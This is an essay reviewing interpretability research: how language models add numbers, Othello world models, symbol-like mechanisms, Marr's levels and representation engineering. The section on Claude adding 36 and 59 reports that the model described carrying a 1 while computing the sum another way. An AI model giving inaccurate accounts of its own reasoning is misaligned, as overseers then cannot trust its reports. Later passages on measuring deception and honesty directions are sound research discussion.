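Addition is a good test case because schools teach a short, exact and completely general rule for it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how the openly available language models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 do arithmetic. It used problems such as 226 − 68 in which each number is a single token. A model that carries would therefore first have to split "226" into digits.

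"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" used activation patching to find a circuit that kept 96 per cent of a language model's performance on arithmetic. A few attention heads copied the numbers to the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model computed the answer. This computation needed only about 200 units per layer, or 1.5 per cent.

Most of these units responded to simple numerical patterns. One became active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded, for example, when the first number was even or when the answer left a particular remainder when divided by a given number. The researchers compared each unit's activity with a list of such patterns and could classify 91 per cent of the most important units. On 226 − 68, many units each raise the score of 158 slightly, along with the scores of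 many wrong answers, and 158 gets the highest total. The researchers called this a bag of heuristics because the order of the rules doesn't matter.

To test the explanation, they switched off all the units for one pattern. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on problems that didn't. They also switched off the units, across several patterns, that should matter for a particular problem. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other units. In Pythia, switching off 25 such units per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, so the heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

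Nikankin and colleagues tested whether Llama's errors come from gaps in a collection of separate rules. They found that problems Llama got wrong had slightly more matching units than problems it got right, but the units' combined push toward the correct answer was weaker. They also acknowledge that they chose the list of patterns themselves, so a unit might fit "answers between 150 and 180" while doing something that people would find less natural to describe.

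### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They too used GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

When they compared the activations for different numbers, they found one direction along which the numbers lay roughly in order, together with patterns that repeated every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They therefore modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a weighted combination of

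$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

With only one period, this is a helix, a curve that goes round a circle as it moves along a line. The model can add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum of the angles | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
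| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 (or 195) |

Using the last circle alone would make the answer sensitive to small errors. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so an error of 10° would change the answer by almost 3. On the circle with period 10, they are 36° apart, so the same error would not change the answer.

To check whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation for one number with the fitted helix for another. This raised the score of the corresponding answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the other number's real activation and 3.09 for a fitted curve with no repeating part. Removing the helix harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation. On three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a standard summary of the activations, so the models probably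 represent more about numbers than the helix captures.

They then found that the activations at the last position are close to a helix for the answer. MLP layers 14 to 18 build this helix, and later layers turn it into a word. Of the 20 most important attention heads, 11 mostly move the two original numbers to the last position. They conclude from this that the models use the clock algorithm, which adds angles by multiplying coordinates.

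The evidence for the helix is much stronger than that for the clock. A model that stores numbers on a helix would presumably store the answer there too, however it computed it, and the pizza algorithm also ends with the answer's angle. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they could not isolate the multiplication in the model, and that the clock may be one of several methods working together.

### Ninety-two or so, ending in five

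Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

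Neither path needs a carry. In column addition, the carried 1 makes the tens digit 9 instead of 8, but here the rough estimate does. This may help explain why researchers have struggled to find a carry in Llama, where one apparent carry turned out to be a parasite feature.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer again with this longer prompt and found the same features as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model's explanation differed from its method because it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to find its own way of getting the answers.

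A child who forgets to carry would answer 85. So would a model whose rough estimate came out at 88, since 85 is the nearest number ending in 5. One wrong answer isn't enough to tell the two methods apart, but a larger set could be. Forgetting to carry always makes the answer too small and only affects sums that need a carry, whereas a poor estimate could make the answer to any sum too large or too small.

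The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active outside arithmetic exercises. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when the next measurement would end, and in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The journal's numbering starts from about 1960, which puts volume 36 in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model changed the year from 1995 to 1998.

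This rule is narrow, since it covers only one pair of last digits, but the model applies it very widely, so a heuristic need not be tied to a particular kind of text.

### Do these accounts conflict?

The helix and the heuristics mostly describe different parts of the same process. The helix describes how the models represent numbers, and the heuristics describe what individual units do with that representation. A unit that adds up a few of the helix's waves and responds only above a threshold will be active for certain sums, such as all those ending in 5 or all those near 90. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that most of the important units in GPT-J could be approximated this way. When they replaced the units' real inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance those units supported. Claude's two paths also correspond quite well to the slow and fast circles in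 the table, although some of its features, such as one for sums that begin with 9, don't fit this scheme.

The remaining disagreement is about the word "algorithm". Nikankin and colleagues say the models don't use one, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say they do. Yet in the approximate remainder algorithm for modular addition, each unit also favours a set of possible answers, and the right answer gets the most support. Many narrow units can amount to a general procedure if someone can briefly describe how they fit together and use that description to predict which units exist and what the model will do on new sums. The helix partly meets this condition for numbers below one hundred, but GPT-J represents three-digit numbers noticeably differently, so the same description may not extend far beyond that range.

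Models can also use a general method and a shortcut at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues found both when Claude named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Some of the influence on the answer "Austin" went through "Texas", as it would in two-step reasoning, and some came directly from "Dallas", as it would if the answer were memorised.

### Longer sums and larger models

The studies described so far used short numbers and fairly small models. Research from 2026 on longer sums in larger models is mostly behavioural, but it bears on how far the methods generalise. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that every leading model tested became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Among three models from 2025, two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9 per cent of errors in Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 per cent in GPT-5 and 92.4 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one kind, the model in effect shifts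 one of the numbers sideways before adding. These shifting errors often recur at regular intervals as the numbers grow, probably because the models read digits in groups.

The other kind is a wrong carry in a borderline case, where the model carries when two digits add up to 9 or fails to carry when they add up to 10. A sum of 9 is the hardest case for a system that roughly estimates the size of the lower digits, but the school method treats it the same as a sum of 4, since neither needs a carry. The errors therefore look more like the result of Claude's rough estimate than of the procedure Claude described, though only a study of the model's internals could confirm this.

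The number of borderline carries matters too. If a model gets each one wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, it will get a sum with $n$ of them right with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 2 per cent and 20 borderline carries, this is about 67 per cent. *AI-rithmetic* finds that the errors largely fit the formula. Falling accuracy on long sums is therefore weak evidence against a general procedure, because a person who followed the school method with only occasional slips would show the same decline. Fodor and Pylyshyn's followers have long made a similar point about people, who lose track of sentences with several nested clauses even though they know the grammar.

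*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of a language model, saved at different stages of training, on addition. The models got between 96.8 and 100 per cent of sums right when a carry ran through every column, but only 65.6 to 73.8 per cent when the digits merely looked as if they would produce a long run of carries. Difficulty therefore did not depend simply on how much carrying a sum required. A program that worked through the columns should not do worse on the second kind of sum. Perhaps the models had learned that certain digits usually go with long carries, and relied on this even when it was false.

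The prompt can also affect which method a model uses. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests a formula that predicts accuracy on addition from the length of the numbers. The formula fitted Gemini Flash and a DeepSeek model but failed completely for Gemini Pro, whose errors followed no clear pattern. The researchers suggested this was because Gemini Pro used different algorithms for different lengths. When they told it to split each number into a list of digits and write out every step, without using the word "addition", its errors also fitted the formula.

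This resembles Smolensky's distinction between following written instructions and using skilled intuition. A model that writes down each digit and carry keeps them as separate variables in the text, where it can read them back. This doesn't show that the model has a variable for the carry in its activations when it answers without writing out the steps.

### Othello

Unlike addition, a board game has a hidden state to keep track of. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million randomly generated Othello games, given only as lists of moves. Its preferred next move was illegal only about once in 10,000 times, and probes could read the board from its activations. To check that the network had not memorised games, they trained another one without any games that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, which left out nearly a quarter of all possible games. The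 second network still made very few illegal moves in the games it had not been trained on.

Li and colleagues also changed the activations so that a probe read a different board, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on that altered board. The network made about 0.1 mistakes per board on average, compared with about 2.6 when they left the activations alone. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. Many people took this as evidence that a model trained only to predict sequences can learn a model of the world that produces them.

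In 2024, a group that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager examined how the Othello network works out the state of the board, and found many local rules. One such rule might be that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 have certain contents, the disc on B4 changes colour. Individual units often responded to a pattern like this in one part of the board. The researchers found no sign of a single procedure that applied the rules of Othello across the whole board.

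Local rules would be enough for perfect play in Othello. A player captures a straight line of opposing discs by placing a disc at one end when the other end already holds one of their own. The standard board allows only 960 combinations of a new disc's square and a far end, excluding new discs on the four central squares, which are full from the start. A network could store a separate rule for each combination. It would then compute the right function and keep track of every square, but it would have no rules for a larger board, where a person who knows the game could play straight away. Nikankin and colleagues make a similar contrast with arithmetic, where no list of narrow rules is likely to cover every possible sum.

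So people who agree about all the evidence can still disagree about whether the network has a world model. The swaps are good evidence that the network has internal variables that match the board. The local rules are evidence about how the network updates those variables and how far we should expect its ability to extend.

Other tests suggest that the match with the board depends on the training data and the task. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) checked whether networks treat two move sequences alike when both lead to the same position. A network trained on random games did this well, but one trained on tournament games did it badly, even though most of the moves it predicted were legal. In 2025, they trained Othello networks further to output the board. When the networks got the board wrong, the incorrect board often had the same legal moves as the real one, which suggests that the networks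 had kept little beyond the information they needed to predict moves.

### Symbol-like mechanisms

Yukang Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for variables in a simpler setting. They gave language models, chiefly Llama 3.1 70B, a few short sequences of unrelated tokens in a pattern such as ABA, and then an incomplete one. After "dax wug dax" and "blick fep blick", the model should continue "lorp zim" with "lorp". Because the tokens are arbitrary, knowledge of particular words doesn't help the model.

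They found attention heads that seemed to work in three stages. Heads in the early layers detect which tokens are the same and replace each token's identity with its role, A or B. Heads in the middle layers work like the induction heads that complete a surname, but on the roles, so they predict that an A comes next. Later heads find the token with that role and copy it to the output. When the researchers patched activations between prompts with different patterns, the model's predictions changed much as they would if the heads worked this way.

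Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt (2023) found another mechanism of this type. Given a text stating that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, a model has to link each name to the right country. It seems to do this by adding one vector to both "Alice" and "France" and a different vector to both "Bob" and "Thailand". Swapping the vectors on the two names made the models output Thailand as Alice's country. This answers part of Fodor and McLaughlin's objection, because changing the added vector alone has the effect one would expect of changing a separate part, even though the vector doesn't have units of its own.

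The sequences in these experiments use only two roles and very simple patterns, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn were concerned with thoughts that can contain other thoughts, to any depth. A researcher who looks for heads that compute roles may overlook other processes that contribute to the answer. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that such circuits are often brittle. Small changes in grammar, for example, can break the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between Mary and John. The circuits' components are sturdier, and researchers have found the same ones used in different tasks and languages.

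### If networks can do it, do minds need symbols?

Newell and Simon claimed in 1976 that any system capable of general intelligent action must be a physical symbol system. Keller and Eisenmann point out that nothing in the design or training of a language model explicitly encourages it to represent or manipulate symbols. Griffiths and colleagues therefore reconsider the classic evidence that human minds represent and manipulate them.

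This evidence was that people combine ideas systematically, produce an unlimited range of new sentences and learn quickly from a few examples. Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks now do all of these to a comparable degree when judged by the same standards as people. In one study, about 67 per cent of the sentences that GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. People are also less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. For example, both people and language models are more likely to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable.

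Some of the best evidence comes from meta-learning, in which a network is trained on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023) taught people an invented language in which "dax" meant a red circle and "dax fep" meant three red circles. When people then learned a new colour word, they interpreted it with "fep" according to the rules about 80 per cent of the time. A standard transformer with no built-in symbols, trained on thousands of similar languages, did about as well and made many of the same mistakes. But it became systematic only because its training rewarded this, so Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that systematicity is an accident of training in networks but not in minds.

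Griffiths and colleagues conclude that behaviour of this kind no longer supports a symbolic account of the mind at Marr's algorithmic level. They still give symbols a role at the computational level, because language, mathematics and computer code are symbolic systems that both people and networks learn to approximate, and describing the learner's task requires describing these systems.

Philosophers who favour symbols have other evidence. Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum argued in 2023 that studies of vision, infants and animals all support the existence of internal representations with separate parts that can be recombined. Infants and animals can't read, so this evidence doesn't depend on skills a network could learn from text. Language models also need trillions of words, while children need perhaps 10 to 100 million, and networks trained on as much language as a child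 gets are much less capable. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for networks that learn from more realistic experience.

Nobody yet knows whether the networks are free of symbols, which is the larger difficulty for their argument. If language models behave systematically because training has given them something like variables and rules, then systematic behaviour may be a sign of symbols in networks as well as in people. Griffiths and colleagues recognise this possibility, and Taylor Webb, one of the five, also worked on the study that found heads computing the roles A and B. Their conclusion is best supported for tasks where researchers have looked inside the network and found no separate variables. When Claude adds two-digit numbers, for instance, it gets the answer that carrying would give, but researchers have found no carry.

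## At which level should a network be explained?

Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. Researchers who accept this finding can still disagree about whether it describes an algorithm. Davies and Khakzar place sparse autoencoders and activation patching, close relatives of the methods behind the finding, at Marr's level of representation and algorithm. Ku and colleagues place both at the level of implementation, and use the algorithmic level for what researchers infer from behaviour, such as patterns of error. He and colleagues, who surveyed neuroscience methods that might help with networks, divide things up in a third way:

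| What researchers do | Ku and colleagues | Davies and Khakzar | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw inferences from behaviour | Algorithmic | Not placed | Computational |
| Decode or probe activations | Implementation | Algorithmic | Algorithmic |
| Train sparse autoencoders | Implementation | Algorithmic | Algorithmic |
| Patch activations | Implementation | Algorithmic | Implementation |

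### Three ideas of the algorithmic level

Ku et al. pair each level with a discipline. Psychologists infer algorithms from behaviour, and neuroscientists study the cells that carry them out. On this view, a network's units correspond to neurons, so anything researchers learn by examining its internals counts as implementation. Davies and Khakzar argue that a researcher can have every weight and still not know what the network represents. They assign whatever supplies that missing description to the algorithmic level. He et al. mostly classify a finding by whether it concerns a particular component. The features of a sparse autoencoder are patterns across many units, so they count as representations, whereas patching one attention head tests that specific head and so counts as implementation.

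Psychologists had much the same argument in 1985. Donald Broadbent objected that the network models of Rumelhart and McClelland described only the implementation of memory, so psychological experiments were hardly relevant to them. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that their models specified representations and processes, and were therefore alternatives to other psychological theories at the algorithmic level.

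Marr distinguished his levels by the questions they address, and one method can help answer questions at several levels. He et al. illustrate the levels with three claims about a language model. The computational claim is that the model completes sentences grammatically. The algorithmic claim is that it finds the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and then picks a matching verb. The implementational claim is that a certain set of units encodes the subject's number. A patching experiment could support either the algorithmic or the implementational claim.

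It therefore makes more sense to assign levels to claims than to methods. Suppose patching shows that a particular head in GPT-2 small copies the name it attends to. If the model were retrained from different random weights, other heads might do the copying. The claim that the model copies a name would still hold, even though the claim about that head would not. A researcher who calls a finding algorithmic should expect it to hold after this sort of change, and can test whether it does.

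The classification also affects what outsiders can learn about models whose developers keep the weights private. If behavioural experiments are the way to study algorithms, outsiders can study the algorithms of these models. In one of Ku and colleagues' examples, GPT-3 rated how similar musical notes are. Its ratings fit a helix, as people's do, because it rated notes an octave apart as more alike than some closer pairs. But by Anderson's mimicry argument, such results can only narrow down the possible combinations of representation and process, so fitting a helix to the ratings doesn't show that the model stores one.

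Ku and colleagues and He and colleagues both accept that the line between algorithm and implementation is unclear in networks. He and colleagues suggest that this is because a neuron's computation depends on a great deal of cell chemistry, whereas an artificial unit only adds up its inputs and applies a simple function. One could also say that the computer chip is a network's real implementation and the weights are software, since the same weights can run on different chips.

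Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, relates the levels to the people who need an explanation. He uses Marr's scheme to separate questions about what a system does, why, how and where. In his example, a bank uses a trained system to estimate the risk of lending to an applicant. The teller who operates it has to know what kind of information to enter and which output matters. The engineers who maintain it need to find the internal variables that turn the inputs into the output, so that they can change them. An official may need to check that it obeys anti-discrimination laws. Zednik concludes that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person, and that an explanation that satisfies the engineers may be useless to the teller. This is a good reason not to look for one correct level, but anyone who offers an explanation still has to show that it is true.

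### Working down from the training objective

Ku and colleagues recommend the computational level as a starting point. People wrote the training objective, so they understand it much better than they understand the trained network. Reasoning from the objective of next-word prediction led researchers to predict that GPT-4 would count 30 letters more accurately than 29.

They also suggest comparing a model with the ideal solution to a problem and using the lower levels to explain any departure from it. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, so a model that gives rain a 60 per cent chance and no rain a 50 per cent chance is off by 0.1. Some more complicated combinations of probabilities should equal 0. When Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked GPT-4 for probabilities, these combinations departed from 0 systematically, much as they do when people judge probabilities.

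They also asked for the same probability repeatedly. GPT-4's answers varied most for events of middling probability and least for events that were nearly certain or nearly impossible. Someone who judged a probability by imagining $n$ cases and counting how often the event occurred would show the same pattern, because the variance of such an estimate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

With ten imagined cases, the variance of the estimate is 0.025 when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.009 when $p$ is 0.9. This pattern suggests an algorithm, but the evidence is weak because answers near the end of any scale have less room to vary.

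The main problem with starting from the objective is that a network may not learn what its trainers intended. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly saw a cat, but networks trained to recognise objects tended to answer "elephant". Geirhos and colleagues point out that one can say either that the network and the human visual system both recognise objects, by different algorithms, or that they compute different functions, since the network recognises textures. They don't think either description is more correct. But nobody could have chosen between the two, or even thought of the second, by reading the training objective.

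Most chatbots are also trained on more than one objective. After learning to predict text, they go through further training that rewards answers that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct. An account based on next-word prediction therefore probably explains only some of a chatbot's behavior.

### Joining behaviour, steps and parts

Vilas and colleagues want explanations that cover all the levels at once, with findings at each level limiting what is plausible at the others. Their example is a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". They start by defining the task. A fact consists of a subject (France), a relation (capital) and an attribute (Paris), and the model has to supply the attribute when given the subject and relation.

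For the algorithm, they adapt a proposal by Bilal Chughtai and colleagues. The model raises the scores of words associated with the subject, does the same for the relation, adds up the scores and picks the highest. With made-up numbers:

| Candidate | Boost from "France" | Boost from "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| French | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rome | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The full version has a further boost for the subject and relation together. Without it, the model might make mistakes such as answering "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, because Sydney is strongly linked with Australia and somewhat linked with capital cities.

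Vilas and colleagues then add a level that most versions of Marr's scheme lack, for the basic operations from which the algorithm is built. (Marr and Poggio had four levels in 1976, and later writers dropped one.) Their candidate here is a key-value memory. Each entry has a key vector $k_i$, which detects a pattern in the activations $h$, and a value vector $v_i$, which the entry adds to the output in proportion to the match:

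$$\text{output} = \sum_i \max(0,\ k_i \cdot h)\, v_i$$

One key might respond to "France", and its value might raise the scores of "Paris" and "French". A memory made of such key-value pairs has the same form as an MLP layer with one hidden layer of units, so the middle MLP layers are a natural place to look for its implementation.

Spelling all this out is useful because each part can then be shown to be wrong. If the keys that respond to "France" have values that don't favour French things, the proposal fails, even if ablating those layers impairs the model's recall of facts. Vilas and colleagues also ask how likely an experiment would be to show that a proposed mechanism is absent when it is, and recommend at least comparing the results with those from an untrained network. They admit that their extra level is hard to separate from the algorithmic one, since both are described in similar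 terms. Whether an operation is basic depends on evidence that the network uses it widely, which resembles Pylyshyn's problem of deciding what counts as one step.

He et al. also want explanations at all levels, but put more weight on studying behaviour first. To study deception, for example, researchers would first have to decide what counts as deception in a language model and find out when it happens. They could then ask how the model represents the truth and whether it separately represents an intention to mislead, and only after that look for the circuit involved.

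The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has argued for the opposite order, starting with the brain's activity and asking what it could be for. Words such as "memory", he points out, are much older than neuroscience and may not match anything the brain does. The same worry applies to "deception", since a model that bluffs in a game and a model that invents an excuse may have little in common internally. According to He and colleagues, their approach could detect this by checking whether the same representations are at work in both cases. That seems right, provided that researchers are willing to give up the original category if the representations differ.

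Budding and Zednik (2024), in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, propose a more specific goal. They think that many methods for explaining AI systems describe either a system's behavior or its internal parts without showing how the two are connected. Some fit a simpler model to the system's inputs and outputs. LIME, for example, makes many small changes to an input and fits a linear formula to the resulting changes in the output. The formula may show that pointy ears matter when a network labels a picture "cat", but not whether anything inside the network represents pointy ears. Other methods generate the image that most activates a unit. They may reveal a detector for pointy ears without showing how it affects the label.

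A cognitive model, as Budding and Zednik use the term, must both reproduce a system's behaviour and match its causal structure closely enough to guide interventions. They think mechanistic interpretability and causal abstraction are starting to produce such models. In one case, researchers proposed that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third, and they searched the network for a state that functioned as the intermediate sum.

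Budding and Zednik describe one way to find candidate models, which is to take a method that engineers already use and ask whether the mind uses it too. Gerd Gigerenzer called this strategy "tools to theories". It has worked well at least once. In the 1980s, Richard Sutton developed a learning method for computers that adjusts its predictions by comparing each one with the next, and neuroscientists later found dopamine neurons whose firing resembled the method's error signal. But as He and colleagues note, people usually train a network because they have no algorithm for the task. Budding and Zednik likewise doubt that researchers could list the possible causal models for something as broad as next-word prediction.

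Their two demands are also weaker than they look, because an algorithm can meet both if the alignment map is flexible enough. A cognitive model of a network therefore has to pass further tests, such as predicting behaviour on new kinds of input.

### Do the parts of a model have to be parts of the network?

Many philosophers of science hold that explaining a phenomenon means describing the mechanism that produces it. In an influential account from 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly bring about some result. In the circuit that completes "Petunia Durs" with "ley", the entities are two attention heads, and their activities are attending and copying. Their organisation matters too, because the heads work only in the right order.

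Craver calls a description with gaps a mechanism sketch. The gaps can be hard to notice, because words such as "encode", "produce" and "represent" fill them without explaining how anything happens. "The middle layers store facts" is such a sketch. It names an entity, but "store" is vague until someone describes how the layers respond to a subject and what they add to the output. Vilas and colleagues don't object to sketches as long as researchers go on to fill the gaps, since a sketch can help them decide what to look for next.

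In 2011, Craver and David Kaplan proposed a stricter rule, that a model explains a phenomenon only if at least some of its variables correspond to components or activities of the mechanism, and the relations between those variables correspond to causal relations in the mechanism. That year, Craver and Gualtiero Piccinini also argued that psychologists' models that explain anything are sketches of mechanisms, with the physical details left out.

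Daniel Weiskopf disagrees and thinks that a cognitive model can explain behaviour very well even if its parts don't match parts of the brain. One of his examples is a model of object recognition that John Hummel and Irving Biederman published in 1992. It recognises a mug, say, as a cylinder with a curved handle at the side, so it has to keep track of which features belong to the cylinder and which to the handle. It does this by making the units for one part fire at the same moment, using links that carry signals infinitely fast. Hummel and Biederman knew that no brain could contain such links. According to Weiskopf, the model can still explain how people recognise objects, because the links stand in for some process that groups features.

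The infinitely fast links seem a better example of a useful gap than of a complete explanation, because one still wants to know what actually does the grouping. But Weiskopf has a stronger point about systems in which one group of neurons contributes to several functions and each function draws on many groups. In such a system, a psychologist could correctly describe the functions and their causal relations without being able to identify a separate part of the brain responsible for each function.

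This is often true of trained networks, which can store variables along diagonal directions, so a model's two separate variables may not map onto two separate units. A defender of mechanisms can still accept the model by counting a direction as a component. A direction can pass Craver's own test for a component, which is roughly that changing the component changes the behaviour of the whole, and setting the whole to work changes the component. Craver and Weiskopf therefore disagree much less about networks than about brains, where experimenters can rarely change one direction of activity without changing others. The remaining disagreement is about evidence, because a researcher who posits a variable that nobody can find or change in the network has only behaviour to support it.

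### Circuits and populations

David Barack and John Krakauer (2021) distinguished two ways in which neuroscientists explain thought. They named the older one after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes around 1900. A Sherringtonian explanation describes particular neurons, their connections and the signals between them. For example, when someone steps on a pin, sensory neurons excite cells in the spinal cord, which excite the motor neurons that pull the foot away.

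They named the other after John Hopfield, who in 1982 described a network that stores memories as stable patterns of activity. Take three units, each either +1 or −1, that store the pattern (1, 1, −1). The connection between two units is the product of their stored values, so $w_{12} = 1$, $w_{13} = -1$ and $w_{23} = -1$. Now start the network at (1, −1, −1), with the second unit wrong. That unit receives

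$$w_{12} \times 1 + w_{23} \times (-1) = 1 + 1 = 2$$

which is positive, so it switches to +1 and the memory is complete. Had the first or third unit been wrong, the others would have corrected it in the same way. The natural explanation is that the network's state moves to the nearest stable pattern. A Hopfieldian explanation describes such movements, or the transformation of one space of patterns into another, and says little about individual cells.

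Valerio Mante and colleagues (2013) gave an explanation of this type for monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of dots, depending on a signal. Activity in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex reflected both features whichever one they were judging, so the brain had not blocked the irrelevant feature early on. The researchers trained a recurrent network on the same task and found that its activity moved along a line towards one choice or the other. The signal changed which feature pushed the activity along this line. Few units would have revealed this on their own, because most responded to a mixture of features.

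Studies of small circuits give another reason to look at populations. Astrid Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated about 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that controls a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Roughly 450,000 of them produced a realistic rhythm, though their connection strengths varied widely. A list of the connections in one animal would therefore include many details that don't matter to the rhythm.

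Circuit research on networks is mostly Sherringtonian. Representation engineering, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the Hopfieldian view as its model. To study honesty, they give a language model pairs of prompts that differ in whether the model should answer honestly, and record its activations. In the simplest version, they subtract the average activation for the dishonest prompts from the average for the honest ones:

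$$v = \bar h_{\text{honest}} - \bar h_{\text{dishonest}}$$

The position of a new activation along $v$ is then a measure of honesty, and adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations should make the model more honest:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Finding a single direction for honesty takes far less work than tracing a circuit, and it can be enough for someone who only wants to detect or change a behaviour. But it is an incomplete explanation even by Hopfieldian standards, because it shows only where honest and dishonest states lie, whereas Mante and colleagues described how the state moved and what moved it.

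Vilas and colleagues treat the choice between circuits and populations as a choice of which parts to describe. Either kind of part can carry out an algorithm, so neither view belongs to one of Marr's levels. Both views can also be true of the same system. In the three-unit network, for example, anyone can check from the connections that the state will move to the stored pattern.

Calling the direction $v$ "honesty" is a further step, and a risky one. Neuroscientists face this problem when they see activity in a brain region and conclude that the person is using the mental process usually associated with it. Russell Poldrack (2006) worked out how much this inference is worth for Broca's area, a region well known for its role in language. In a large database of brain-imaging results, the area was active in about 19 per cent of comparisons that involved language and 8.5 per cent of those that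 did not. If language was as likely as not to begin with, activity in the area raises its probability to only

$$\frac{0.19}{0.19 + 0.085} \approx 69\%$$

A direction in a language model needs the same check. It may perfectly separate honest prompts from dishonest ones but also respond to fiction, uncertainty or quoted speech. If so, a high reading is weaker evidence about honesty than it seems. Shah and colleagues' caution about comparing a model's effort with a person's also applies here. Giving part of a network a psychologist's label doesn't show that the part plays the role the label has in a theory of people. Researchers can run a model on thousands of other texts to see what else activates the direction, which is far harder to do with a brain.

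### What if there is no short explanation?

The explanations so far assume that there is an algorithm short enough for people to understand. Lillicrap and Kording doubted this in 2019. To recognise a thousand kinds of object, a network has to contain a lot of information about what they look like, and a description that omits this information cannot fully specify how the network recognises them. Lillicrap and Kording recommended explaining a network by its architecture, objective and learning rule, which can be described briefly, and suggested that neuroscientists might likewise make more progress on how brains develop and learn.

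Attempts to shrink networks give some support to this. In 2015, Song Han and colleagues removed as many connections as they could from AlexNet, an image-recognition network, without making it less accurate. This reduced its weights from 61 million to 6.7 million, which is still too long a list of numbers for anyone to understand.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott extended the argument to language models in a 2025 article in *AI Frontiers*, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They compare these models to the weather and other complex systems, which scientists study through large-scale patterns and not by tracking each molecule, and doubt that anyone could compress such an enormous model into an explanation that fits in a human head. They recommend working from the top down, as in representation engineering. (Hendrycks helped to develop that method.)

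A study by Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) is a fair test because it used a large model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights. They examined how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, and found attention heads that seemed to represent an option's place in the list, such as "second". This explained the heads' behaviour well when the options were labelled A to D, but only partly when the labels were random letters.

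The procedure for using a table of sums, "find the pair and read off the answer", is very short, though the table has 10,000 entries. Similarly, a language model may retrieve many thousands of facts by the same few operations. People could understand those operations without holding all the facts in mind. Lillicrap and Kording's argument shows that the contents must be long, but not that the operations are numerous. They would be numerous in a large bag of heuristics.

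An explanation based on training code is also longer than it sounds. The code that trains an image recogniser may take fewer than 100 lines, but the result also depends on more than a million training pictures. A fair comparison of length should count those pictures as well as the contents of the trained network. Zhong and colleagues also found networks with the same design and task that seemed to add by different methods, and no one could work out from the training code alone which method a given network had learned.

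Training can explain some things about a network that its circuits can't. Geirhos and colleagues retrained a network on pictures with scrambled textures, and it came to rely more on shape. This is good evidence that the original training data had caused the network's reliance on texture, and it also showed how to change that reliance. Similarly, He and colleagues argue that researchers can describe how induction heads complete a repeated sequence and still not know why training produces them.

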